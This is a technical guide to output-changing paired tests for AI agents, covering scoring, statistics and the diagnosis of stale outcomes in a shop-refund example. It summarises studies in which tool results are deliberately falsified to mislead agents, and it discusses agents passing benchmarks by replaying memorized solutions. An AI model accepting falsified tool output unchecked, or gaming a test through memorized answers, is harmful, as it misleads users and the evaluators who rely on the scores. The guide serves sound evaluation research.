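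Some runs will crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. The tester should decide beforehand whether to count a crash as a failure or drop the whole pair, then check that the conclusion holds both ways. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports both results for changes to a robot model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The modified model succeeded in 90.7% of runs with crashes excluded and 90.5% with crashes counted as failures, so the choice hardly mattered.

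### The matched control edit

A *matched control edit* is similar in size and location to the output-changing edit but leaves the correct outcome the same. It measures how much any edit of that kind lowers the agent's performance.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why this comparison matters. A model changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patient gender and writing style on treatment advice, and only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant after comparison with a paraphrase. The method can still detect real effects, since it found gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from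 their biographies.

Yang and colleagues matched the size of the two edits by having a language model paraphrase about the same share of the text as the gender swap had changed. Size may matter less than expected. *AgentDiff* (2026) found that edits to the meaning-bearing words of a request changed agents' answers 18.9 percentage points more often than edits to its presentation, and the gap was 19.7 points among edits of similar size. Matching is still worthwhile in a database, where it takes almost no effort.

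In the shop, the output-changing edit raises #1063 from $80 to $130. A good control raises the same order to $90, which changes the same value but leaves #1058 as the right answer. Raising #1041 from $120 to $170 would also leave #1058 as the right answer, but it would be a worse control because it would make #1041 the largest delivered order. An agent that always refunds the largest delivered order would then fail both the control and the changed version, and the tester might conclude that any edit confuses the agent, when the agent is following a consistent wrong rule. The control should therefore also leave the answers given by the listed shortcuts unchanged.

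### Two baselines that ignore the state

The tester should also run two simple programs on the changed version. Both should fail, and if one passes, the pair has a fault.

The first baseline is a blind replay of the agent's successful run on the original, which the tester should run on all three versions. The replay should pass the original, which confirms that the reset works. It should normally pass the control too. If it doesn't, the control edit did more than intended and changed which actions work. If the replay passes the changed version, either the right outcome didn't change or the checker is too lenient.

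A replay can also fail for irrelevant reasons, such as a moved button or an expired session code. The second baseline, a *fixed-answer policy*, avoids this by producing the old outcome directly. In the shop, this policy is the replay by order number, which refunds #1058 every time. If it passes the changed version, a lucky click can't be the reason.

The tester should also check how well the best single answer scores across the whole set of changed versions. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question and the edits turn "no" into "yes" in 70 of 100 pairs and "yes" into "no" in the other 30. A program that always answers "yes" gets 70% of the changed versions right, so 72% would be an unimpressive score for an agent. But that program gets no pair right, because each pair contains one "yes" and one "no".

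### Scoring the pairs

The main score is *pair success*, the share of pairs in which the agent is right on both versions. It follows the same idea as the contrast consistency that Gardner and colleagues introduced for text. Let oᵢ be 1 if the agent is right on the original version of pair i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the same for the changed version. Over n pairs,

pair success = (1/n) Σᵢ oᵢcᵢ

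average accuracy = (1/2n) Σᵢ (oᵢ + cᵢ)

Pair success multiplies the two results in a pair, so it is 1 only if both are right, while average accuracy gives half credit if only one is. An agent that replays memorized solutions, passing every original and no changed version, has an average accuracy of 50% and a pair success of zero.

Two more scores describe failures on the changed version. The *stale-outcome rate* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets the original right but, on the changed version, still produces the outcome that was right before the edit. The *remaining error rate* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets the changed version wrong in any other way.

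The following numbers are invented. An agent attempts 100 different tasks, each in an original and a changed version, with one run per version:

| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Of the 28 pairs in which the agent was right only on the original, 19 ended in the stale outcome. Pair success is 52% and the stale-outcome rate is 19%. The remaining error rate is 25%, which counts the other 9 pairs and the 16 in which the agent failed both versions.

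The first agent, A, has an average accuracy of 68%. Another invented agent, B, reaches the same average in a very different way. It is right on both versions in 60 pairs, only on the original in 8, only on the changed version in 8, and on neither in 24. Two of its failures are stale outcomes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions | 80% | 68% |
| Changed versions | 56% | 68% |
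| Average accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| Pair success | 52% | 60% |
| Stale-outcome rate | 19% | 2% |
| Remaining error rate | 25% | 30% |

An ordinary benchmark, which contains only the original versions, would rank A well ahead of B, although their average scores are equal. Comparing the results within each pair shows that B makes more mistakes of other kinds than A but hardly ever repeats an outdated answer.

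The same effect appears in real data. In Gardner and colleagues' study, editing lowered scores on two datasets by almost the same amount, 15.3 points on sentences about pairs of photographs and 15.0 on yes-or-no questions about a text. Yet contrast consistency was 30.1% on the first and 59.0% on the second, even though each group in the second contained more edited items to get right. Answers can also change while the average barely moves. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making edits that preserve meaning, has an edit that swaps easily confused words. It left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers, because it made some correct answers wrong and happened to correct some wrong ones.

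Agreement between the two versions is not a substitute for pair success. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, ran agents three times on each prompt and measured how often their pass or fail verdicts matched across edits that preserve meaning. By this measure an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and Agent A's 16 pairs with two wrong answers would count in its favour.

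The stale-outcome rate can be too high or too low. It can be too high because the old answer is often an easy mistake. After the price change, an agent can get Ana's refund wrong in four ways: by refunding #1041, #1058, #1070 or nothing. An agent that picked among these at random would end in the stale outcome a quarter of the time, or in about 7 of the 28 invented pairs instead of 19. But errors are seldom random, and #1058 is a tempting mistake because it was delivered and costs more than $100.

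*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) has a useful control for text length. It studies small models that receive notes from another agent, some of which contain an outdated conclusion. With 32 such notes, 94% to 100% of the models' wrong actions matched the outdated value. The control gave one model neutral notes of the same length. The outdated notes lowered its accuracy by 0.15 compared with no outdated notes, while the neutral ones raised it by 0.33, so the harm came from the notes' content.

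The rate of stale outcomes can also be too low, because an agent that gives up never reaches the stale outcome. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents call commands that used to work but no longer do. Under its hardest combination of conditions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls, but only because they ended the task early. A paired test counts such runs in the remaining error rate, so the tester should report both rates.

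### Testing 28 against 4

Could agent A's result be chance? The 52 pairs it got right twice and the 16 it got wrong twice don't favour either version, so the answer depends on the 32 pairs with one right and one wrong result. If the edit made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The *exact McNemar test* calculates how often 32 fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4:

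p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + C(32,2) + C(32,3) + C(32,4)] / 2³²

C(32,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 of the 32 pairs. The sum in brackets is 41,449 and 2³² is about 4.3 billion, so p is about 0.00002, which makes chance a very poor explanation for the drop. The p-value does not measure the size of the drop, which is 24 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 14 to 34 points.

Pairs with matching results don't affect this test. The robot study that dealt with crashes compared two ways of modifying a model on 763 pairs, but their results differed on only 29. One method won 20 of those and the other won 9, for a p-value of 0.0614, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

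Suppose agent A gets 77 of the 100 control versions right, compared with 80 of the originals. This net loss of three pairs could come from three losses and no gains, or from nine losses and six gains. The p-value is 0.25 in the first case and higher in every other, so there is no good evidence that the control edit did harm, though it may have done a little. With nine losses and six gains, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 11.

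This makes it implausible that agent A's score dropped 24 points because the agent is sensitive to any edit in that part of the data. The tester can check this directly by comparing the control and changed versions of the same tasks in the same way, counting the pairs in which the agent gets only one right. Even with the control, the changed version could still have been harder. Changing one price in a table of four orders adds no work, but an edit that puts the right order on the second page of a long list does. To find out why the 19 stale outcomes happened, the tester has to look at the trajectories.

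### A control that altered the meaning

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, from March 2026, has the opposite design. Most of its edits should leave the answer unchanged, and only the control alters the meaning. It tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems. Seven of its eight relations, or rules for changing a problem, preserve the meaning. One of the seven leaves the problem unedited, to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The other six paraphrase the problem, reorder its facts, lengthen it, shorten it, or present it as an academic or a business question. The control, called "contrastive", adds comparisons with other scenarios or common misconceptions.

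To score an answer, the researchers used software to convert it and the reference solution into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the two lists were. The contrastive edit was the only one that lowered the average score of all seven models, with drops of between 0.088 and 0.449. The researchers conclude that misleading context easily distracts models.

That may be right, but the control can't establish it, because they scored the answers against the original reference solution. If the added text changed the problem, a model that responded to the change would lose points for doing so. Even if the right answer stayed the same, a model that discussed the comparison before answering would have produced a text less similar to the reference. The lower scores therefore show that the models reacted to the added text, but not whether the reaction was a mistake.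 An output-changing test would need a new reference solution for each altered problem.

The scoring also affects the study's headline result, that a small model, Qwen3-30B, was the most stable. A model counts as stable on an edit if its score moves by less than 0.05, and Qwen3-30B was stable 79.6% of the time. The published percentages for all seven models match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight relations, so they seem to include the contrastive edits. If they do, a model that ignored those edits would be rated more stable. Hermes-4-70B was stable only 50.7% of the time but had the highest average score, 0.667 compared with 0.514 for Qwen3-30B. Each problem and edit was run only once, so some of these differences are noise.

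### Intervals for a few runs and for groups of tasks

Testers often run each version only three times, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly with so few runs. Let p̂ be the observed success rate, R the number of runs and z = 1.96. The usual interval, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/R )

If all three runs fail, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, leaving no uncertainty after only three runs. An agent with a true success rate of 12.5% fails all three runs 67% of the time, and each time the interval misses the true rate.

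D'Oro and colleagues took success rates from about 19,500 DigiWorld configurations, estimated a plausible true rate for each, and simulated new runs. With three runs, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. DigiWorld is a hard case for the Wald interval because most configurations either failed every run or succeeded in every run.

They recommend the *Wilson interval*, which has this centre and half-width:

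centre = ( p̂ + z²/2R ) / ( 1 + z²/R )

half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/R ) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R² )

The extra terms keep the interval from shrinking to a point. They also pull its centre toward 50%, strongly when there are few runs and hardly at all when there are many.

| Successes | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% to over 100% | 21% to 94% |
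| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

In the simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time for any number of runs, even one. But after three runs of one version of a task, the interval is wide, so it gives little information about the true rate.

An interval for a whole test set must also account for how the runs are grouped. In DigiWorld, each run belongs to a configuration, each configuration to a task template, and each template to an app. An agent that can't use the date filter in a banking app will fail every configuration that needs it, so 60 failed runs may all reflect one weakness. A formula that treats those runs as independent gives an interval that is far too narrow.

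The remedy is a *hierarchical bootstrap*. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new dataset at random from the observed one, allowing repeats, and recomputing the score. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. The hierarchical version draws templates within each app, then configurations within each template, then runs within each configuration. D'Oro and colleagues don't redraw the 15 apps because they chose them deliberately, so the result doesn't extend to other apps.

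They tested this by simulating 200 evaluations of 15 apps, with eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration:

| What the bootstrap redraws | How often the 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and templates | 95% |

The 17% depends on how much templates differ in difficulty. In another simulation with much smaller differences, redrawing only the runs gave 60% coverage, and the full method gave 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. The choice of method can also change whether one agent appears better than another. When D'Oro and colleagues compared Claude and Gemini app by app, three apps had a clear winner under the Wald interval but not under the hierarchical bootstrap.

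For paired tests, each bootstrap draw has to keep the original, changed and control versions of a task together to preserve the pairing. Xu and colleagues do this by redrawing whole task instances, jointly for all models and conditions. The McNemar test has the same weakness as the simple interval, because it assumes that the pairs are independent. Agent A attempted 100 different tasks. If it had attempted ten requests with ten edits each, its 28 losses might have come from three requests that it handles badly, and the p-value of 0.00002 would be much too small. In that case, the tester should use the hierarchical bootstrap, redrawing requests first.

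The tester must also decide how to score a pair when each version is run more than once. If the agent succeeds in two of three runs on the original and one of three on the changed version, matching each original run with each changed run gives nine combinations. Two of these are right on both versions, so the pair scores 2/9. The tester could instead require all six runs to be right, but that score falls as the number of runs rises, so an agent tested three times can't be compared with one tested five times.

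If the budget is limited, extra tasks usually improve the estimate of the overall score more than extra runs do. In D'Oro and colleagues' data, success rates had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across templates within an app, but only about 0.05 across configurations of one template after allowing for chance. Extra runs are more useful for finding out what the agent does on one particular pair.

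### Variant sets that agents can memorize

Changed versions stop working as a test once an agent has seen them. Suppose a benchmark publishes Ana's task with #1063 at $80 and at $130. A blind script can't pass both, but a script that reads the price of #1063 can, by refunding #1058 if the price is $80 and #1063 if it is $130. It gets perfect pair success without ever applying the conditions in the request. A script could cover 100 tasks in three versions each with only 300 stored solutions. A language model trained on logs from the public set could memorize these solutions without anyone intending it.

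A larger set makes this harder, although the number of configurations can overstate how much. DigiWorld has 3.2 million, but that counts each pairing of task and database about 100 times, with different themes and starting screens that don't change the right answer. An agent that could handle any theme and starting screen would have to store roughly 32,000 answers, one for each pairing, which is still a lot. D'Oro and colleagues ran 7,740 attempts per model on randomly drawn configurations, so a new draw would consist mostly of configurations that earlier runs had not used.

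With a reference solution, a tester can also generate new states for every evaluation. *EnvLunch*'s software alters a database by deleting 30% of the rows in every table that has at least 20, removing the records linked to them, and multiplying each column of measurements by a random factor. It never changes the columns that identify records. These edits are far larger than one price change, so they are hard to match with a control, but the tester can produce as many as needed.

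Raj and colleagues cite success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench, a public set of real software bugs, as of February 2026, and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, which adds new bugs continually. They present this as a sign that models have seen the older tasks. But the newer bugs could also be harder, and the two leaderboards may not list the same agents.

A cleaner check is to generate one batch of variants, publish a random half and keep the other half private. The halves are equally difficult on average, so if a later agent does much better on the public half, it has probably benefited from having seen it. Outsiders can't inspect the private variants for invalid pairs, but the tester can publish the generator and the checks, keep the random seed secret, and release each batch after retiring it. A variant is also no longer strictly private once the tester has sent it to a model on a company's servers,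 because the company may keep the logs and train on them.

Fresh variants don't help if they all follow the same pattern. If the generator always makes the newest delivered order the right one, an agent can learn to refund that order and pass every changed version, even new ones. The generator should vary which order is right, and the tester should run simple rules like this on each new batch, alongside the fixed-answer policy.

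## Finding out why an agent failed the changed version

The checker's verdicts don't show why agent A produced its 19 stale outcomes. A memorized solution would explain them, but so would a misread date, an outdated index or a search that missed the record. To narrow this down, the tester reads the trajectories and then reruns the agent under altered conditions.

### What each cause looks like in the trajectory

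Suppose #1063 now costs $130 and the agent has still refunded #1058.

| Cause | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the changed record | No tool result includes the new price |
| It read the record and ignored it | A tool result shows $130, but the agent never mentions #1063, or still gives its price as $80 |
| It read the record and reasoned wrongly | The agent notes the $130, then decides that 9 March is later than 12 March |
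| The edit made the task harder | Far more steps than in the original, repeated searches, or a guess near the step limit |
| A tool was broken | An error message, or a result that doesn't match the database |

The tester should first search the tool results for the new value, because an agent can call the right tool without seeing that value. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents run a chemistry simulator through a tool that returns only the last 4,000 characters of the output and a list of the files the run created. An agent can run the simulation correctly and still miss the number it needs unless it opens the right file. A shop tool that cuts off long lists could hide #1063 in the same way.

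The share of runs in which the new value reached the agent is worth reporting alongside the stale-outcome rate. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that tools returned to data-analysis agents. An altered result appeared in only 74% to 86% of runs, depending on the software that ran the agent, partly because agents called different tools. Tao and Yin therefore use only the runs that contained an altered result to calculate how agents respond to one.

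If the new value did reach the agent, the agent may have failed to find the right item, or found it and then mishandled it. Chung and colleagues measure these separately on their simulated websites. Their *exploration* score is the share of runs in which the last item the agent opened before its final action was the right one. Their *execution* score is the share of those runs that succeeded. Three small agents had almost the same overall success rate, 34% to 37%, but one of them, UI-TARS, found the right item more often than another, GUI-Owl (49.2% against 43.3%), and then succeeded less often (73.9% against 78.6%). In the shop, an agent that never opens #1063 has an exploration problem, and one that opens it and then refunds #1058 has an execution problem.

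Chung and colleagues also line up a failed run with a successful run of the same task and find the last state that both passed through. The failure began with the agent's next step, which for most agents was most often opening the wrong item's page. For a paired test, the successful run should also come from the changed version, for instance from another attempt or another agent. Comparing the failed run with a run on the original version is less useful. The agent receives the same information in both versions until the first tool result that the edit affects, so any earlier difference between the two runs is due to chance.

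The distinction between "ignored" and "reasoned wrongly" is the least reliable part of the table because it depends on the agent's explanation of its decision, and a model can write a sensible explanation for an action it would have taken anyway. An agent that writes "#1058 is the latest order above $100" after seeing the new price may have misread the order data, or it may have started from the memorized answer.

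In robot tests such as LIBERO, the direction of the robot's movement is a clearer sign of why it failed. In *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* (2025), Pang, Zhao and colleagues found that the robot model OpenVLA succeeded only when the object was at one of the two positions it had seen in training, and never more than half the time. It reached for one of those two positions at random, wherever the object was.

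### Four follow-up runs

Trajectories suggest a cause, and a follow-up run can test it by changing one condition. Four such runs cover most cases:

| Run | If the agent now succeeds | If it still gives the old outcome | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the agent the orders directly | It had trouble finding or opening the record | It has the data and doesn't use it properly | Whether it would have used a record that it found by itself |
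| Hide what the tools return | The answer is leaking from somewhere | It has the old answer stored, or can guess it | Whether it relied on the stored answer when it could see the data |
| Clear its stored memory | Its notes carried the old solution | The cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the model's training | Which note did the harm |
| Reverse the edit | The agent and the tools still work | This is now the correct outcome | Whether it reads anything, since a replay also passes |

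**Handing over the record.** The tester should give the agent all four orders, because handing over only #1063 would hint that this order matters. The orders are best placed in the first tool result, since an agent may give more weight to text in the request than to text from a tool. The task is still easier this way because the agent doesn't have to search. Doing the same with the original version shows how much easier.

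**Hiding the observations.** The tools accept calls but return nothing useful. Order numbers are arbitrary, so an agent that still refunds #1058 must have got the number from a source other than the tools, and the tester should check that it wasn't in the instructions or the agent's notes. The same result on a yes-or-no question would be much weaker evidence of memorization, because the agent could have guessed.

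*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a way to measure such a default. The researchers removed the list of available tools, asked a model ten times which tool it would use, and took the share of the most common choice. Over 300 requests, this share averaged 0.61 to 0.78 for the six models tested, so models often favour the same tool without being told what exists. A tester looking for replay should count how often the agent names #1058 in particular, because an agent that answers "no refund" ten times out of ten has a strong default that isn't the old solution.

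The tester also has to block every route to the data. In a small test described in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers hid an error message that a coding agent had already seen. In all nine cases, the agent ran another command and got the same error again. It never did this when the message stayed visible. Similarly, an agent that gets an empty list of orders may look for the prices in Ana's emails.

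Clearing an agent's memory can remove knowledge it needs along with the old solution. In a study of robot agents covered below, success fell from 81.7% with notes to 46.7% without them. The tester should therefore rerun the original version without memory as well. If the agent fails that too, its failure on the changed version without memory is little evidence of whether the old solution caused the first failure.

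**Reversing the edit.** Setting #1063 back to $80 should make #1058 right again. If the agent now fails, something other than the edit has changed, such as a tool, the model or the reset procedure. If the edit had several parts, the tester can reverse them one at a time to find which one causes the failure.

For each of the four altered runs, the tester also has to rerun the changed version without the alteration, the same number of times. The tester chose these pairs because the agent failed them, and an agent that solves a task half the time will solve about half of such pairs on a second attempt without any help. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 10 fresh runs of the changed version and in 9 of 10 when it receives the orders directly. If receiving the orders directly made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of such experiments. A gap between 3 and 6 successes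 would appear much more often, so the tester would need more runs.

### How much robot agents reuse from their notes

Memory is the easiest of these causes to study, because the tester can read what the agent stored and compare it with what the agent did. Yao, Zou and colleagues did this in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (November 2026) with robot agents that ran on GPT-6 Astra. The model controlled a simulated two-armed robot by giving target positions for its arms. After each of up to 15 practice episodes per task, the model rewrote a file of notes, which could include coordinates. The notes then stayed fixed for 510 test episodes across 26 tasks.

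In seven of the tasks, the objects were always in the same layout, in practice and in the test. In the other 19 the layout varied, so a test layout could be new. For each test episode, Yao and colleagues counted the movement targets that were within 1 cm of a coordinate in the notes. As a baseline, they ran the same model on the same scenes without the notes and compared its movements with the same stored coordinates. The table shows the median share of matching targets in successful episodes:

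| Layout | Successful episodes | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 109 | 76% | 3% |
| Varies, and this one occurred in practice | 93 | 22% | 0% |
| Varies, and this one is new | 215 | 11% | 0% |

The baseline makes the 76% convincing. Agents reaching for the same cup will give similar positions anyway. With a looser cutoff of 3 cm, the agents without notes matched 34% of the time on the unchanging layouts. At 1 cm, almost none of the matches are coincidental, so the agents were taking coordinates from their notes.

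But the 76% isn't a failure to read the environment, because the objects were where the notes put them and reusing the coordinates was sensible. The 11% suggests that the agent mostly stops reusing them when the layout changes, which is what matters here. Over the 15 tasks that included both kinds of layout, it succeeded slightly more often on new layouts (87.5%) than on familiar ones (83.1%).

The 11% covers only successes, though, and an episode in which the robot replayed old coordinates in a new layout would probably have failed and so been left out. Yao and colleagues also examined the 93 failures. In 41 of them, at least a quarter of the movement targets matched stored coordinates, and 27 of those 41 were on tasks with an unchanging layout. That leaves 14 of the 62 failures on tasks with varying layouts. By this cutoff, copied coordinates can explain at most about a quarter of those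 62 failures.

On the unchanging layouts, 27 of 31 failures involved reuse, but so did most successes. In a nut-tightening task, more than half the movement targets matched the notes in each of the six failures and each of the 14 successes. Finding a replayed action in a failed run therefore doesn't prove that the replay caused the failure. The tester has to check whether successful runs contain it too.

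Notes can also mislead an agent without any copying. In one task, a robot had to put a pen in a holder. Four of its seven practice successes had registered during a small, late adjustment, so the notes recommended such adjustments, although the model had written that it didn't know why they worked. The robot succeeded in 5 of 20 test episodes. In each of the 15 failures, at most 5% of the targets matched the notes. Searching for copied coordinates would not have revealed this cause, but running the agent with its memory cleared might have.

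### Whether agents drop advice that no longer applies

*MemHarness* provides a measurement closer to a paired test, since its edits are meant to make a remembered piece of advice wrong. In this system a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, retrieves advice from earlier tasks and rewrites it for the situation at hand. It can leave the advice unchanged, adapt it or reject it. The 2,000 edits, which change what the agent observes and not the stored memory, are split evenly between two environments, ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

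| | Unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, original observation | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld, edited observation | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| WebShop, original observation | 0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop, edited observation | 0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The model responds to small factual changes, as the researchers conclude, but only weakly. In ALFWorld, it left the advice unchanged for 37.3% of the edited observations, only 8.7 points less than before the edit, although the edit was supposed to make the advice useless. In WebShop, it rejected nearly three quarters of the advice even when the advice applied, so a rejection is poor evidence that the model responded to the edit.

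The researchers scored only the rewritten advice and never ran the tasks, so the 37.3% is not the share of cases in which the agent would act on outdated advice. They also report no human check that each of GPT-5.1's edits did what it should. In one example, the advice begins "If you cannot find a mug in nearby cabinets or drawers" and tells the agent to search the countertops instead. Once the edit has put a mug in the drawer, that condition is no longer met, so the unchanged advice does no harm and a sensible agent would take the mug. To find out how often the advice misleads the agent, one would have to let it continue from both observations and count the outdated actions.

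In a separate test, the researchers swapped the situation recorded with each piece of advice for one from another memory chosen at random. Rejections in ALFWorld rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 84.3%. This supports the claim that the model compares the two situations, but doesn't show how it handles a change in the environment.

### When tools contradict what a model knows

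A tester can clear notes but can't clear what a model learned in training. The alternative is to make a tool return something else and observe which source the model follows. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) defines a *tool-memory conflict* as a question q to which a model f gives different answers with and without its set of tools T:

f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

The definition doesn't determine which answer is right. In an output-changing test, the answer with tools should be preferred unless the tool itself is at fault, in which case that answer should be rejected.

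Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, ran the same agent under three conditions, with the same prompt, tools and number of steps. The tools returned true results, no useful results, or misleading ones, such as paragraphs from the wrong pages. The scores for the first two rows measure the overlap with the words of the correct answer, and the others are the percentage of correct answers:

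| Task and model | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In the "hide the observations" run (middle column), GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from its training alone. When it saw misleading results, it almost never gave those answers. So a model can have an answer stored and not use it when a tool returns something else. A hidden-observation run therefore can't establish the cause of a stale outcome by itself. It shows that the old answer is available to the agent, but not that the agent relied on it when it could see the data.

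The harm depended on the misleading results continuing. When only the early results were wrong and later ones were true, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on the first task, most of the way back to 44.8. The models are now old, and the paragraphs were often clearly off topic, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

Tao and Yin's benchmark, ToxicBench, uses newer models. The agent answers a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tool changes the tool's result without changing the table, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. On 118 tasks with an OpenAI model, the success rate was 92% to 99% with true results and 26 to 39 percentage points lower with altered ones.

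In a smaller comparison on 34 tasks with numbers, using the same agent software, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 100% to 68%. GPT-5.4-mini gave the altered answer without checking or remarking on it in 79% of its runs that contained an altered result, and Claude did so in 26%. Tao and Yin count separately the runs in which an agent checked the data and still gave the altered answer. This happened especially when the check could also return altered data. A person judging whether the task had succeeded agreed with the automatic scoring on 96% of 200 runs.

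Tao and Yin built these tables themselves, so the models probably had no memorized answers that conflicted with the tool's output. The results are good evidence that agents accept what tools return about unfamiliar data, but they don't show what agents do when a familiar benchmark's data has changed. Testing the second case requires a model that had a chance to learn the original answer.

### When ignoring the new value is right

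In Tao and Yin's test the table is unchanged and the tool's result is false, so the right answer stays the same. An output-changing test does the opposite, because the data really has changed and every tool should reflect it. The two tests expose different agents. Suppose that in one test #1063 really costs $130, and in the other it still costs $80 but the first tool result wrongly shows $130:

| Agent | The price really changed | Only the first tool result changed |
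|---|---|---|
| Replays "refund #1058" | fail | pass |
| Believes the first result it gets | pass | fail |
| Checks the price in a second place | pass | pass |

An agent that repeats a memorized solution does well on tests with false tool results because it ignores all results, while an agent that believes every result does well on output-changing tests. A tester who runs only one of the two tests could therefore mistake the agent that passes it for a careful one. A careful agent needs a second source to check a result against, and if every source repeats the same false result, no agent can be expected to notice.

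An agent that resists a tool's output in an output-changing test isn't always at fault, since it depends on whether the output deserved trust. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) summarizes earlier findings that models tend to accept outside evidence when they are unsure of their own answer, and keep their answer when the evidence seems too absurd. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT kept a wrong belief more than half the time when shown correct evidence.

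The tester should therefore make believable edits. A price of $130 for a shirt is ordinary, but $130,000 looks like a typing error, and an agent is right to stop and ask about it. The edit should also be in a source the agent is supposed to trust. If the new price appears only in an email from a stranger, the agent should still rely on the shop's database for what Ana paid. Finally, it helps to edit private data, such as an order, rather than public facts, because an agent that rejects a database entry placing the Eiffel Tower in Lyon isn't repeating a memorized solution.

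When an agent rejects a plausible value, the trajectory usually shows signs of it. An agent that distrusts the price will often look it up again or mention the discrepancy, and an agent that is repeating a memorized solution has no reason to do either. But an agent can distrust a value without showing it.

### Learning the task or learning the interface

An agent trained on recorded successful runs may also fail because it learned which buttons and commands usually follow one another instead of how to do the task. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 environments with a method called PIPE. They renamed the actions available to the agent and kept everything else the same, including the description of what each action does. One set of new names used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless tokens. Like the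 renumbering of #1058, this changes the right actions but not the required end result.

Renaming the actions sharply lowered some trained agents' scores. AgentLM-14b, a model trained on recorded runs, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. In one example, a trained agent kept calling "click" although the environment had listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. Models without such training almost never called an old name.

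Synonyms are a fairer test than meaningless names, because the meaningless names themselves cause part of the drop. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training on these runs, scored 36.2 on the same tasks with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms, and only 1.25 with meaningless names.

Gu and colleagues also trained several models themselves, on recorded runs from a different benchmark, and so could compare each one before and after. Two of their results differ sharply:

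| | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-14B before training | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-14B after training | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B before training | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B after training | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Qwen3-14B kept nearly all of its improvement when the names changed, so it had learned something about shopping tasks that didn't depend on the names. Gemma3-4B lost most of its improvement when synonyms replaced the names, and all of it when meaningless names did. Gu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches both knowledge that depends on the names and knowledge that doesn't, in proportions that vary with the environment.

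They then measured the preference directly by offering each action under two names at once, the original and a synonym. For each task k, let n_ori and n_syn be the number of calls to each name. *Interface reliance* is the typical ratio between them:

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[ (n_ori + 1) / (n_syn + 1) ] )

A value of 1 means no preference. The added 1s prevent a division by zero when an agent never uses one of the names. In ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM model scored 15.5 and the untrained GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. On WebShop, the AgentLM model scored 1.00, although its performance had collapsed there when the original names were gone. An agent can evidently show no preference when both names work and still fail when only the new one does, so both measurements are needed.

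For an output-changing test, this matters mostly when the edit requires the agent to take different actions. The action names are the same in both versions, so an agent that has memorized them can still use them. But suppose the edit lowers the approval limit, so that the agent now has to ask for approval, which it rarely did in training. It may read the new limit correctly and still fail because it doesn't know how to make that call.

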